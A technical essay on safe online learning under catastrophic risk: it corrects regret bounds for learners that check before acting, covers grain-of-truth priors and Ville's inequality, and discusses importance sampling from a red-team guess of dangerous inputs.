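The bound is vacuous for a million rounds. A learner that checks in every round trivially has a regret of at most T, while the theorem's bound is 1.2T even when the estimates are perfect. With H = 1, the bound falls below T only after about 2.8 million rounds. For 10¹² rounds, it is below T if H is below about 83. But a learner that made one decision a second would need about 32,000 years to complete 10¹² rounds, and one that made a thousand a second would need 32 years.

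A designer who knows H can do better. With

z = H^(2/3) · T^(1/6) and γ = H^(1/3) · T^(−1/6),

the ratio z/γ is H^(1/3) · T^(1/3), and the terms (z/γ)√T, HT/z and γT all equal H^(1/3) · T^(5/6). The remaining term, HB/z, is of order H^(2/3) · T^(2/3), which is no larger as long as H is at most √T. The same condition keeps γ from exceeding 1. So the bound grows with the cube root of H instead of with H itself. For H = 64 and 10¹² rounds, this choice lowers the bound on regret from about 80 per cent of T to about 45 per cent.

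However, H depends on the cap. Suppose the controller estimates that the fast setting causes 1,000 units of expected damage a day, when the true figure is 100. With a cap of 10, the ideal rate and the estimated rate are both 1, so the error makes no difference. If the designer raises the cap to 1,000, the ideal rate falls to 0.1 but the estimated rate stays at 1, which is ten times too high. The calculation above is valid only if H is large enough for the new cap.

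### Repairing the original proof

The original theorem bounds regret by B + (T + B)/z, without H. The omission appears to be a mistake, since the lemma from which the theorem follows includes H. A learner that checks H times as often as necessary gives up H times as many rounds, so the bound needs the factor. A constant H does not change the exponent, but it can change the size of the bound a lot. For 10¹² rounds and an H of 50, the stated bound is about 10 per cent of T, while the corrected one is about 64 per cent.

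The original bound on the checks also omits the base rate. It uses a bound on the sum of the overestimates as a bound on the sum of the checking probabilities, although b can be larger than â. Adding γT corrects this. With the theorem's choice of parameters, γT equals T/z, so the corrected bound is at most twice the original.

More seriously, the proof treats L as an upper bound on Exp3's regret in every run, but Exp3's standard bound applies only to an average over runs. The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) distinguish three kinds of guarantee. A bound on pseudo-regret compares the learner's average payoff with that of the single arm that is best on average. A bound on expected regret is stronger, because it compares the learner with whichever arm turned out best in each run. A high-probability bound limits the regret in all but a fraction δ of the runs. The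 theorem claims a high-probability bound, but the proof derives it from a guarantee about averages. The difference matters because Exp3 does fail badly in some runs, as Lattimore and Szepesvári's example shows.

The distinction matters most when the adversary reacts to the learner's earlier choices, as it may in this model. In *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Dani and Hayes (2006) consider an earlier algorithm whose expected regret is of order √T when the payoffs don't depend on its choices. They construct payoffs that do depend on its choices and make its expected regret at least of order T^(2/3). In the model with checks, the estimates span a range of order T^(1/3). Multiplying a regret of T^(2/3) on payoffs between 0 and 1 by this range would make it linear in T, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

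One repair is to replace Exp3 with an algorithm that has a high-probability bound. Dani and Hayes provide one whose regret is of order √T with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary, and the chance of a larger regret falls exponentially. The exponent remains 5/6, but the constants change. A further small correction is needed because the original proof applies Azuma's inequality to the best arm as if that arm were known in advance, whereas against an adaptive adversary the best arm depends on chance. The proof can instead apply the inequality to all K arms, with ln(3K/δ) replacing ln(3/δ) in that step. With two arms and a δ of 0.05, this increases N by about 8 per cent.

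The alternative is to keep Exp3 and accept a bound on pseudo-regret. If we take averages in every step of the proof, the errors in the estimates cancel and N drops out, so B equals L. For a million rounds, the bound then falls to about (44 + 13H) per cent of T, which is no longer vacuous if H is 4 or less. Individual runs may still do much worse than this average, but a designer only has to worry about their regret, because the ceiling on the probability of disaster applies to every run.

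### A tighter range

The original proof allows for estimates as low as −z/γ. An estimate could be that low only if the learner checked an arm with damage at the cap at just the base rate, but such an arm has an ideal rate of 1, so the learner checks it every time. In general, S is at least −za and b is at least a, so S/b is at least −z. The estimates therefore lie between −z and 1/γ, a range of width z + 1/γ rather than the (z + 1)/γ used in the original proof. With a cap of 10 and a base rate of 0.1, the width is 20 instead of 110. By the same argument, no single error exceeds the larger of z and 1/γ.

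This changes the best choice of parameters to z = T^(1/4) and γ = T^(−1/4). L and N are then both of order T^(1/4) · √T = T^(3/4), and T/z and γT also equal T^(3/4). The regret and the number of checks therefore grow as T^(3/4) instead of T^(5/6). The only new step is an observation about how often the learner checks dangerous arms.

The numerical improvement is larger than one would expect from the exponents. For two arms and a δ of 0.05, the bound for a million rounds falls to about (41 + 4.4H) per cent of T, which is below T for any H up to 13. For 10¹² rounds, it is about (1.3 + 0.1H) per cent of T. These figures use the standard Exp3 constant for L, so a high-probability guarantee still requires the repair described above. The higher cap also raises the upper bound on the probability of disaster, but only from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a million rounds.

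### Where the rate T^(2/3) comes from

The exponent of 5/6 was a proof of concept, and the stated hope was to get closer to 2/3. This target comes from partial monitoring, a general theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback may or may not reveal the reward. The minimax regret of a problem is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, explain that the minimax regret of every partial monitoring problem is zero or grows as √T, as T^(2/3), or at least linearly in T.

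Ordinary bandit problems are in the √T class because a learner finds out how good an arm is by using it. Problems in the T^(2/3) class lack local observability. Roughly, this means that to find out which of two good actions is better, the learner must sometimes take an action it knows is worse than both. Checks are actions of this kind because they earn nothing but provide information that deployment rounds, which can earn a reward, do not.

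The exponent comes from a trade-off between the loss from checking and the loss from choosing the wrong arm. Suppose that no arm is dangerous and that the learner makes n checks. It can't reliably distinguish two arms whose rewards differ by less than about 1/√n. If it settles on the wrong one, it loses up to about T/√n over the run, and the checks themselves add a loss of up to n. The sum n + T/√n is smallest when n is (T/2)^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is about 6,300 checks and a total loss of about 18,900 units, or 1.9 per cent of T.

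In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues study this trade-off in a model where the learner always receives the reward of its chosen arm but must give up a fixed amount c to see it. The same model appears as the "active" bandit in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A content moderation system, for example, may have to pay a human to find out whether its decision was right. Tucker and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order c^(1/3) · T^(2/3), including the amounts given up to see rewards. The trade-off is the same in the model with checks when no arm carries any risk. If the rewards are all close to 1/2, a check loses about 1/2, so it is like an observation with c = 1/2. No method can therefore be expected to achieve regret of lower order than T^(2/3) in the model with checks.

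### Whether later algorithms reach it

Several algorithms reach T^(2/3) regret when observations are costly but nothing is catastrophic. The simplest, by Tucker and colleagues, runs a standard bandit algorithm that observes its rewards for the first n rounds, where n is of order (T/c)^(2/3), and never observes again. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that if the rewards come from fixed distributions, any policy can be converted into a two-phase policy like this without increasing its regret. They simulate the original policy, move all the rounds in which it observes to the beginning, and then commit to one of the arms it would have played unobserved. This doesn't increase the regret because an early observation is worth exactly as much as a late one.

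This reasoning fails against an adversary, which can wait for the second phase and then change the rewards. In the model with checks, it could also change the risks, as far as the learner's estimates allow. A learner in an adversarial environment has to keep observing until the end, so the checking rate never falls below γ.

There are also algorithms for the adversarial case. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) introduced a model in which the learner can observe any number of arms in each round at a price of c apiece, including arms that it did not pick. In this model Tsuchiya and Ito achieve a regret of order

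(cK ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T ln K)

against an adversary. If the rewards happen to come from fixed distributions, the same algorithm has a regret that grows only logarithmically with T, and it doesn't need to know in advance which kind of environment it faces. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, extend this to problems in which the learner sees some information about each round before it chooses, such as the profile of a user who wants a recommendation. Their regret also grows as T^(2/3) against an adversary, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the adversary fixes all the losses before the run begins.

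None of these results applies directly to a learner that faces catastrophes. The adversarial algorithms assume that losses lie in a fixed range, between 0 and 1 for Tsuchiya and Ito and between −1 and 1 for Baudry and colleagues. Rescaling net payoffs to fit would bring back the factor of 1/τ. The substitute payoff avoids this factor, but its range grows with the cap, which has to grow with T to limit the number of checks. The later models also don't include the overestimates, which force the learner to check some arms more often than it would just to learn.

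A rough calculation still suggests that this learner can also achieve T^(2/3), at least on average. The proof above allows for the largest value an estimate can take, but large estimates are rare. An estimate of 1/γ occurs in only a fraction γ of the rounds in which the learner picks the arm, so its mean square is about 1/γ rather than 1/γ². Tsuchiya and Ito start from a bound that uses this fact, since its noise term grows as 1/γ. With catastrophic risks, the mean square of an estimate is at most of order 1/γ + z²a. The ideal rates of the arms the learner picks add up to at most (T + B)/z, so if B ≤ T, the mean squares over the whole run add up to order T/γ + zT. If z and 1/γ are both T^(1/3), this total is of order T^(4/3), and its square root is of order T^(2/3). The checks add HT/z + γT, which is also of order T^(2/3) when H is constant.

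Exp3 may not achieve this, because its analysis counts the noise of every arm equally, including the dangerous arms that it rarely picks. The learner would need a related method whose regret bound weights each arm's noise by how often the learner picks that arm. Such methods exist for ordinary bandits, but none of the papers on costly observations gives the proof for a learner whose mistakes can be catastrophic.

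## Why the prior needs a grain of truth

The regret bound for a learner that checks before acting assumes that the learner's risk estimates are never too low and, in total, not much too high. Bayesian reasoning is one way to produce such estimates. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic model of the environment, and gives each one a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are called posterior weights.

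This procedure only moves weight between hypotheses that already have some, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight never gains any. Suppose inspectors at the chemical plant report every week on whether the fast setting is dangerous, and each report has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. A report of danger multiplies the odds of danger by nine. An agent that starts with odds of one in a million reaches odds of nearly five to one after seven such reports, or a probability of about 83 per cent. An agent that is certain the setting is harmless attributes every report of danger to inspector error. Its estimate is still zero after a thousand such reports, so it keeps running a setting that causes 100 units of expected damage a day.

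An agent that is certain every setting is deadly will also stay certain, however many clean reports it sees. It will never run the slow setting, so it will lose 0.5 units a day for ever. If it had given harmlessness a prior probability of one in a million, seven clean reports would have raised that probability to 83 per cent.

### Three versions of the condition

The remedy is to require that the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, a term from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, in the simplest case by giving those strategies a positive probability, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately. If they also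 know their own payoffs and maximise expected utility, they must eventually play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

Three different conditions are often called a "grain of truth". P(A) is the true probability of an event A, and Q(A) is the agent's initial probability of A. Q(A) is the average of A's probability under each of the agent's hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

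1. Positive weight: one of the hypotheses is exactly P, and its prior weight w is greater than zero.
2. Dominance: for some fixed w greater than zero, Q(A) ≥ w · P(A) for every event A.
3. Absolute continuity: Q(A) is greater than zero whenever P(A) is.

Positive weight implies dominance because Q(A) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w · P(A). Dominance implies absolute continuity because w · P(A) is positive whenever P(A) is.

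Neither implication works in reverse. Suppose an agent predicting tosses of a fair coin gives equal weight to two false hypotheses. Under one, the first toss is certain to be heads, and under the other it is certain to be tails, with all later tosses fair in both cases. The average of the two hypotheses is exactly the fair coin's distribution, so dominance holds with w = 1.

Absolute continuity can hold without dominance. Suppose a machine will fail exactly once, on day n with a true probability proportional to 1/n², and the agent puts this probability at 2⁻ⁿ. The agent rules out no day, so absolute continuity holds. But it underestimates the probability of a late failure by a factor that grows without limit, so no fixed w gives dominance. As long as the machine runs, the agent puts the chance of failure on the next day at one half, while the true chance falls roughly as 1/n.

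Absolute continuity is still a stronger condition than it looks, because A can be an event that takes infinitely long to settle. Suppose that a coin is fair and that the agent considers only two hypotheses, a 40 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of heads. The agent gives every finite record of tosses a positive probability, but it gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being one half, which is certain to happen. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) point out that absolute continuity amounts to prior agreement about which events are possible, and they therefore doubt the relevance of Kalai and Lehrer's result. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 1995) replaces absolute continuity with "almost absolute continuity", as part of the first set of conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating to lead to equilibrium.

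Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the grain of truth property by absolute continuity and call the version with positive weight the strong one. Absolute continuity is too weak for results about catastrophic risk, which need a fixed share w. For example, requiring a guessed distribution of catastrophes to be everywhere at least 1/G of the true one is dominance with w = 1/G.

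### A limit on the total forecasting error

Dominance limits how wrong the agent's forecasts can be in total, however long it runs. Suppose that, given everything so far, the next outcome is a with true probability p(a), while the agent's forecast is q(a). The usual measure of the error is the relative entropy,

D = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Multiplying the agent's forecasts for the outcomes that occurred gives Q(x), the probability that it gave the whole record x at the start. The true probabilities likewise multiply to P(x). Logarithms turn these products into sums, so the expected total error over n rounds is the expected value of ln(P(x)/Q(x)). By dominance, P(x)/Q(x) is never more than 1/w. Therefore

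E[D₁ + … + Dₙ] ≤ ln(1/w).

The number of rounds doesn't appear on the right-hand side. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives this derivation. The result goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work, which Marcus Hutter later extended.

The same limit applies to the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p(a) − √q(a))², because it never exceeds the relative entropy. This follows from applying ln t ≤ t − 1 to t = √(q(a)/p(a)) for each outcome and summing the results, weighted by p(a). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* has a similar proof.

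*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) restates Solomonoff's original version, which is easier to interpret. For forecasts with two possible outcomes, this version limits the expected sum of squared errors in the probability of one outcome to ½ ln(1/w). An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this sum, so the bound also limits the expected number of rounds with errors at least that large.

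The table compares prior weights of 0.01 and 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The first is the weight an agent gives each hypothesis when it has a hundred equally weighted ones. The second could belong to a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit.

| Upper bound over all time | w = 0.01 | w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total relative entropy | 4.6 | 69.3 |
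| Expected number of rounds with an error of 0.1 or more | 230 | 3,466 |
| Total squared Hellinger distance, in at least 95% of runs | 10.6 | 75.3 |
| Total relative entropy, in at least 95% of runs | 108 | 950 |

The second weight is about 10²⁸ times smaller than the first, but it raises the bound on the expected error only by a factor of 15. The 95 per cent figures come from formulas in Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared Hellinger distance is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ), and the total relative entropy is at most

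e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

Lattimore and colleagues show that the second formula is close to the best possible, even though it looks wasteful. In their example, a coin is fair, and the only other hypothesis is that it always lands heads. If the coin starts with a long run of heads, the agent moves nearly all its weight to the false hypothesis, and the expected error in its forecast grows with every further head.

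Absolute continuity alone provides no such limit. The machine in the earlier example is certain to fail eventually, and after that the agent's forecasts are correct. But the expected wait is infinite, because the sum of n · (1/n²) diverges. The agent overestimates the risk on nearly every day of that wait, so its expected total error is also infinite.

Even with a good prior, an agent can have a small total error and still be unsafe. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and the agent estimates that chance at one in a billion. The relative entropy of this forecast is about 0.000006, so with w = 0.01 the bound allows roughly 780,000 such rounds. The model with checks requires that the agent never underestimate the risk in any round, and guaranteeing that takes a different tool.

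### How far the weight of the truth can fall

An agent can avoid underestimating catastrophic risk by acting on the most alarming hypothesis it still considers plausible, but only if the true hypothesis remains among the plausible ones. So we need to know how far unlucky observations can reduce the posterior weight of the true hypothesis.

Let v be that weight before some round. If the outcome is a, the new weight is v · p(a)/q(a), and its inverse is (1/v) · q(a)/p(a). Since a has a true probability of p(a), the expected value of the inverse is

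Σ p(a) · (1/v) · q(a)/p(a) = (1/v) · Σ q(a) ≤ 1/v.

The sums include only the outcomes that can really happen, so the probabilities the agent assigns them add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the inverse weight keeps the same expected value and is a martingale. If they add up to less, its expected value falls and it is a supermartingale.

For example, suppose an alarm sounds each day with a true probability of 0.1, a rival hypothesis puts the probability at 0.5, and the true and rival hypotheses each start with a weight of 0.5. The inverse of the true hypothesis's weight is then 2. An alarm would raise this inverse to 6 and a quiet day would lower it to 14/9, so its expected value after one day is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 14/9 = 2, the same as before. The weight itself rises on average, from 0.5 to about 0.6.

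Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the inverse weight to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. An investor buys at 1/w and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 1/(δw). The price can't be negative, so if the chance of reaching 1/(δw) were greater than δ, the average proceeds would exceed δ · 1/(δw) = 1/w, and the investor could expect a profit. The chance is therefore at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, and it means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δw.

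With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the weight stays at or above 0.0005 for ever in at least 95 per cent of runs. The result holds for any number of hypotheses and any way of choosing actions, and it doesn't require the observations to be independent.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly exact. In their example, the first observation is a 1 with a true probability of δ, but under a false hypothesis it is certain to be a 1. The true and false hypotheses agree about everything that follows. With the same numbers as before, there is a 5 per cent chance that the first observation is a 1. If it is, the weight of the truth drops from 0.01 to about 0.000505. No later observation can distinguish the hypotheses, so the weight stays there. The weight of the truth does tend to 1 when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two hypotheses are the same.

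Therefore, if an agent keeps every hypothesis with a weight of at least δw on its list, the true hypothesis will be on the list in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to choose a positive lower bound for its prior weight, w. The smaller the bound, the more false hypotheses stay on the list.

### How regret depends on the prior weight

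The cost of a small w depends on how the agent uses its beliefs. Thompson sampling is a popular method that draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and takes the action that is best under it. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study how its regret depends on w in the simplest case, with two arms, two hypotheses and rewards between 0 and 1. Over T rounds the expected regret is at most of order

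s · √(T/w),

where s is a constant such that the two hypotheses' probabilities for any reward never differ by more than a factor of s. If w is at least 1 − 1/(8s²), the regret is at most of order s⁴ · √((1 − w)T).

Liu and Li also construct problems on which Thompson sampling does at least this badly, up to constant factors. If w is at most one half and T is at least 1/w, regret can be at least √(T/w)/(168√2). Over a million rounds, that is about 42 units when w is 0.01 and 421 when w is 0.0001. When the prior is good, the lower bound is √((1 − w)T)/(10√2), if T is at least 1/(1 − w). Over a million rounds, this is about 7 units when w is 0.99 and less than one unit when w is 0.9999.

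In the problem for poor priors, the second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ under both hypotheses. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the false one, where Δ = 1/√(8wT). The false hypothesis can therefore trap a greedy learner, which would keep pulling the second arm and get no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Thompson sampling eventually escapes because it occasionally draws the true hypothesis, but it escapes slowly. The learner needs about 1/Δ² = 8wT pulls of the first arm to tell the hypotheses apart. At first it pulls that arm in only a share w of the rounds, so this takes on the order of T rounds. It loses Δ in most of them, for a total loss of order ΔT = √(T/(8w)).

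This dependence on w is much stronger than in the forecasting bound. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected total forecasting error is at most 69.3, but √(T/w) is smaller than T only after about 10³⁰ rounds. The two results are consistent because the forecasting bound counts only errors about what the agent observes, so a learner that keeps pulling the second arm forecasts that arm's payoffs perfectly but still loses Δ on every pull.

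Liu and Li extend the lower bounds to two arms and any countable list of hypotheses, but leave open whether matching upper bounds hold in that setting. They also compare Thompson sampling with Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that combines the advice of several experts, and find the same worst-case dependence on the prior up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds assume no structure relating the hypotheses. With such structure, Thompson sampling can do well even when the true hypothesis starts with very little prior weight.

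None of these theorems covers catastrophes, because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the controller of the chemical plant gives a weight of 0.99 to the true hypothesis about the fast setting and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it is harmless. With Thompson sampling, the controller then runs the fast setting about one day in a hundred. On each of those days it loses an average of 99.6 units relative to the slow setting, so its average loss over all days is about one unit a day, twice what the slow setting earns. Explosions are so rare that a day without one hardly changes the weights. The prior is nearly right, but the agent does badly because it sometimes acts on its least cautious hypothesis.

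### Whether a prior can contain the truth

All these guarantees assume that w is greater than zero, and the usual way to ensure this is to make the list of hypotheses enormous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume only that the true environment belongs to a countable set, and suggest using the set of all semicomputable world-models, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. They argue that this set is large enough to make the assumption "innocuous". With this set, however, the agent may be unable to compute its posterior weights.

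The assumption is harder to defend if the environment contains other agents of the same kind. If a Bayesian agent averages over every computable strategy its opponents might use, the best reply to that average may not be computable. Two such agents would then each give zero weight to the other's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer's work raised what is now called the grain of truth problem. To solve it, one needs a broad class of strategies such that a player whose beliefs cover the class can always find a best reply inside it. According to Wyeth and colleagues, for many years only small classes were known to have this property, and several impossibility results were proved by Nachbar and by Foster and Young.

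The solution relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It avoids contradictions by randomising some of its answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used it to construct a class of environments in which a Bayesian agent has a grain of truth even when it faces other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues extend that work. They concede that the earlier version did not correctly state and prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they provide one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best replies to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, the proof of convergence requires them to use Thompson sampling.

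These strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that converge to them, but nobody can tell how close any given approximation is.

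## Searching for rare catastrophes with an imperfect guess

A prior that gives the true hypothesis some weight helps an agent only once the agent sees evidence that distinguishes that hypothesis from the others. If the hypotheses disagree only about rare situations, such evidence may take a very long time to appear by chance, so the agent does better to choose which situations to examine.

### Minimising bad days

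Christiano posed this choice as an open problem about question answering. Every day a system answers N = 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer just one of them. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable. The problem is to choose which question the human answers each day to minimize the number of bad days.

Christiano measures errors in bits. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the human's actual answer a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if it gave it 1/1,024. He assumes that some good-enough predictor exists and that, on any sequence of questions, the system's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most R = 10 bits. A Bayesian mixture satisfies this bound if it gives the good-enough predictor a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰. On any bad day, the system's expected loss on that day's questions is at least one bit higher than the good-enough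 predictor's.

Suppose the human answers a random question each day. On a bad day, that question reveals on average only 1/N of the excess loss. The excess on the answered questions can't total more than R bits, so the guarantee allows NR bad days, or a million, which is about 2,700 years. *Handling adversarial errors*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives a smaller example. If a learner gets feedback on a random 1 per cent of its decisions, a limit of ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

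Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than min(2ᴿ, N) bad days, which is about 1,000 here. For example, there might be 1,024 equally likely models, each predicting a surprising answer to a different question. One is right, but each human answer tests only one model, so finding it may take about 1,000 days, all of them bad. He would be happy with a guarantee of at most 2ᴿ bad days, or with any bound that doesn't depend on N. A harder version of the problem has a separate question for every string of up to 100 bits, and a bad answer to any one of them can make the day bad. N is then about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which makes NR useless as a bound, while 2ᴿ is still about 1,000.

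If the system keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and at least a thousandth of their total weight is on good ones, standard methods limit the bad days to about 1,000. In these methods, the human answers the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* studies a simplified version with n predictors, of which one is good and the others may be malicious. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner that answers by itself only when all the experts with good records nearly agree, and otherwise asks the human. But it is hard to prove that this works for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

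Christiano wanted a method for opaque predictors, which don't reveal their hypotheses. A large loss on a question doesn't show that such a predictor did badly, because the good-enough predictor also loses bits when the answer is hard to foresee. Only the gap between their losses matters, and without access to the hypotheses there is no clear way to estimate it, even by asking the predictor which questions it will answer badly.

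### A guess about where the danger lies

*Online Learning 2* avoids the opacity problem by giving the learner an explicit guess. Its model has an exploration phase, in which every round is a check, followed by a deployment phase. An arm is now a policy that responds to inputs, and deployment inputs come from a known distribution p. On input x, arm i earns a reward R(x, i) of at most b and has a catastrophe risk of C(x, i). When exploration ends, the learner commits to one arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, that arm's average net payoff must be within ε of the best arm's.

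Each arm has a risk distribution, which is the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe occurs:

qᵢ(x) = p(x) · C(x, i) / Σ p(x′) · C(x′, i).

The learner doesn't know qᵢ but has a guess, gᵢ, that satisfies

gᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/G

for every arm and every input. G is the grain constant. The guess plays the part of a red team, a group that looks for situations in which a system will fail.

At the chemical plant, an input could be the conditions on a given morning. Suppose the fast setting is dangerous only when the feedstock is contaminated, which happens on one morning in a million, and that it then has a one in ten chance of causing an explosion. The overall risk is one in ten million a day, as before. The risk distribution contains only contaminated mornings. If the engineers' guess gives such mornings a weight of 1 per cent, then G = 100. If they used p as the guess and simulated random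 mornings, G would be a million.

Mixing several suspicions can produce a suitable guess. If the mixture includes the true risk distribution q with weight w, then g ≥ w · q, so the condition holds with G = 1/w. A hundred equally weighted suspicions, one of them exactly right, give G = 100. Conversely, any guess that satisfies the condition is a mixture of q, with weight 1/G, and some other distribution.

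### Importance sampling with a cap

Samples from the guess contain far more dangerous inputs than real life does, and importance sampling corrects for this. The learner draws an input x from gᵢ and estimates the damage from arm i as

p(x) · C(x, i) / (gᵢ(x) · τ).

Dividing by gᵢ(x) and multiplying by p(x) makes the estimate right on average. In the plant example, a contaminated morning gives an estimate of 10,000 units, and other mornings give zero. Since 1 per cent of the samples are contaminated, the average is 100 units, which is the true expected damage of the fast setting.

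The estimates can still be very large, so the learner caps them at

z = G(ε + b).

The substitute payoff is the reward on an input drawn from p minus the capped estimate on an input drawn from gᵢ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and G = 100, the cap is 110 units. It lowers the fast setting's average penalty from 100 units to 1.1, so the setting's substitute payoff is −0.2, while its real payoff is −99.1. The substitute payoff is still below the slow setting's 0.5, so the learner correctly chooses the slow setting.

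The following argument, which differs slightly from the original proof, explains why this happens. Let D be an arm's true expected damage, in units of reward. The uncapped estimate equals D · q(x)/g(x). The ratio q(x)/g(x) is at most G and averages 1 over samples from g.

- If D is at most ε + b, the estimate never exceeds G(ε + b). The cap has no effect, and the arm's average substitute payoff equals its real payoff.
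- If D is more than ε + b, the capped estimate is always at least (ε + b) · q(x)/g(x), so it averages at least ε + b. Rewards are at most b, so the average substitute payoff is at most −ε.

Some arm carries no risk and earns at least zero, so the best average substitute payoff is at least zero. Any arm whose average substitute payoff is less than ε below the best must therefore have D of at most ε + b, and its substitute payoff equals its real payoff. The cap never lowers an arm's payoff, so the best substitute payoff is at least as high as the best real payoff. The chosen arm's real payoff is therefore within ε of the best real payoff.

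### The number of samples

A standard method called Median Elimination finds a near-optimal arm by repeatedly sampling the remaining arms and dropping the worse half. Its sample size grows with the square of the payoff range. Applied directly to net payoffs, with inputs drawn from p, it needs a number of samples of order

K(b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ)/ε².

With the substitute payoff, the number is of order

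K(b + G(ε + b))² · ln(1/δ)/ε².

For b = 1, ε = 0.1, G = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the squared factors are about 10¹² and 12,321, so the learner needs about 80 million times fewer samples.

The second formula doesn't contain τ, so the designer can lower τ for more safety without adding samples. A low τ matters because the chosen arm may cause a catastrophe with probability up to τ(ε + b) in each deployment round. If τ is 10⁻⁶, a million deployment rounds could produce about one catastrophe. If τ is 10⁻²⁰, the chance of a catastrophe over those rounds is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴.

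A shortfall of up to ε in every deployment round adds up to εT over T rounds. If the learner also loses up to one unit in each round of exploration, exploration adds a loss proportional to G²/ε². Choosing ε to best balance the two losses makes the total grow as (GT)^(2/3). The learner therefore achieves the T^(2/3) rate that the proof about online checks seemed unable to reach, but only because p stays fixed.

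### Whether G has to be squared

In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, one reader remarked that the conclusion resembles what a learner could achieve by testing an arm repeatedly, and would be surprised if the quadratic dependence on G were necessary. A reply agreed that it almost certainly isn't. The suggested fix was to show that the best arms have damage estimates with a low average and therefore thin tails, and then to use a bandit algorithm designed for such payoffs.

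The estimates lie between 0 and z and average at most ε + b, so their variance is at most z(ε + b), which here is G(ε + b)², or 121. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, then gives a sample size that grows in proportion to G.

This analysis also reduces the number of samples needed when sampling directly from p. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) studies arms that nearly always pay zero and occasionally pay a very large amount, with averages of similar size. The variance of such a payoff grows in proportion to the largest payoff, not to its square. For damage of up to 1/τ that averages 1.1 units, the variance is at most about 1.1 million. The table gives the approximate number of samples for two arms and δ = 0.05, leaving out constant factors.

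| Analysis | Inputs from p | Inputs from the guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the range | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 7.4 million | 81 million |
| Based on the variance | 660 million | 73,000 | 9,000 |

So most of the 80-million-fold improvement comes from comparing two loose bounds. A factor of about 9,000 is a fairer estimate of what the guess contributes.

Plain repeated testing can take even fewer tests. A risky arm's dangerous inputs have a combined weight of at least 1/G in the guess. With G = 100, the learner has a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them in 298 samples, and it can reject any arm that ever shows a risk. A reader proposed this in the comments, and the person who replied first thought it meant testing on ordinary inputs, which would again take a number of tests that depends on 1/τ. The reader had meant inputs from the guess, and both agreed that the method amounts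 to this when τ is zero. The substitute payoff is useful when a tiny risk is acceptable. A learner that rejects every arm with any risk would reject the slow setting if its chance of an explosion were 10⁻³⁰ a day, and it might have no arms left.

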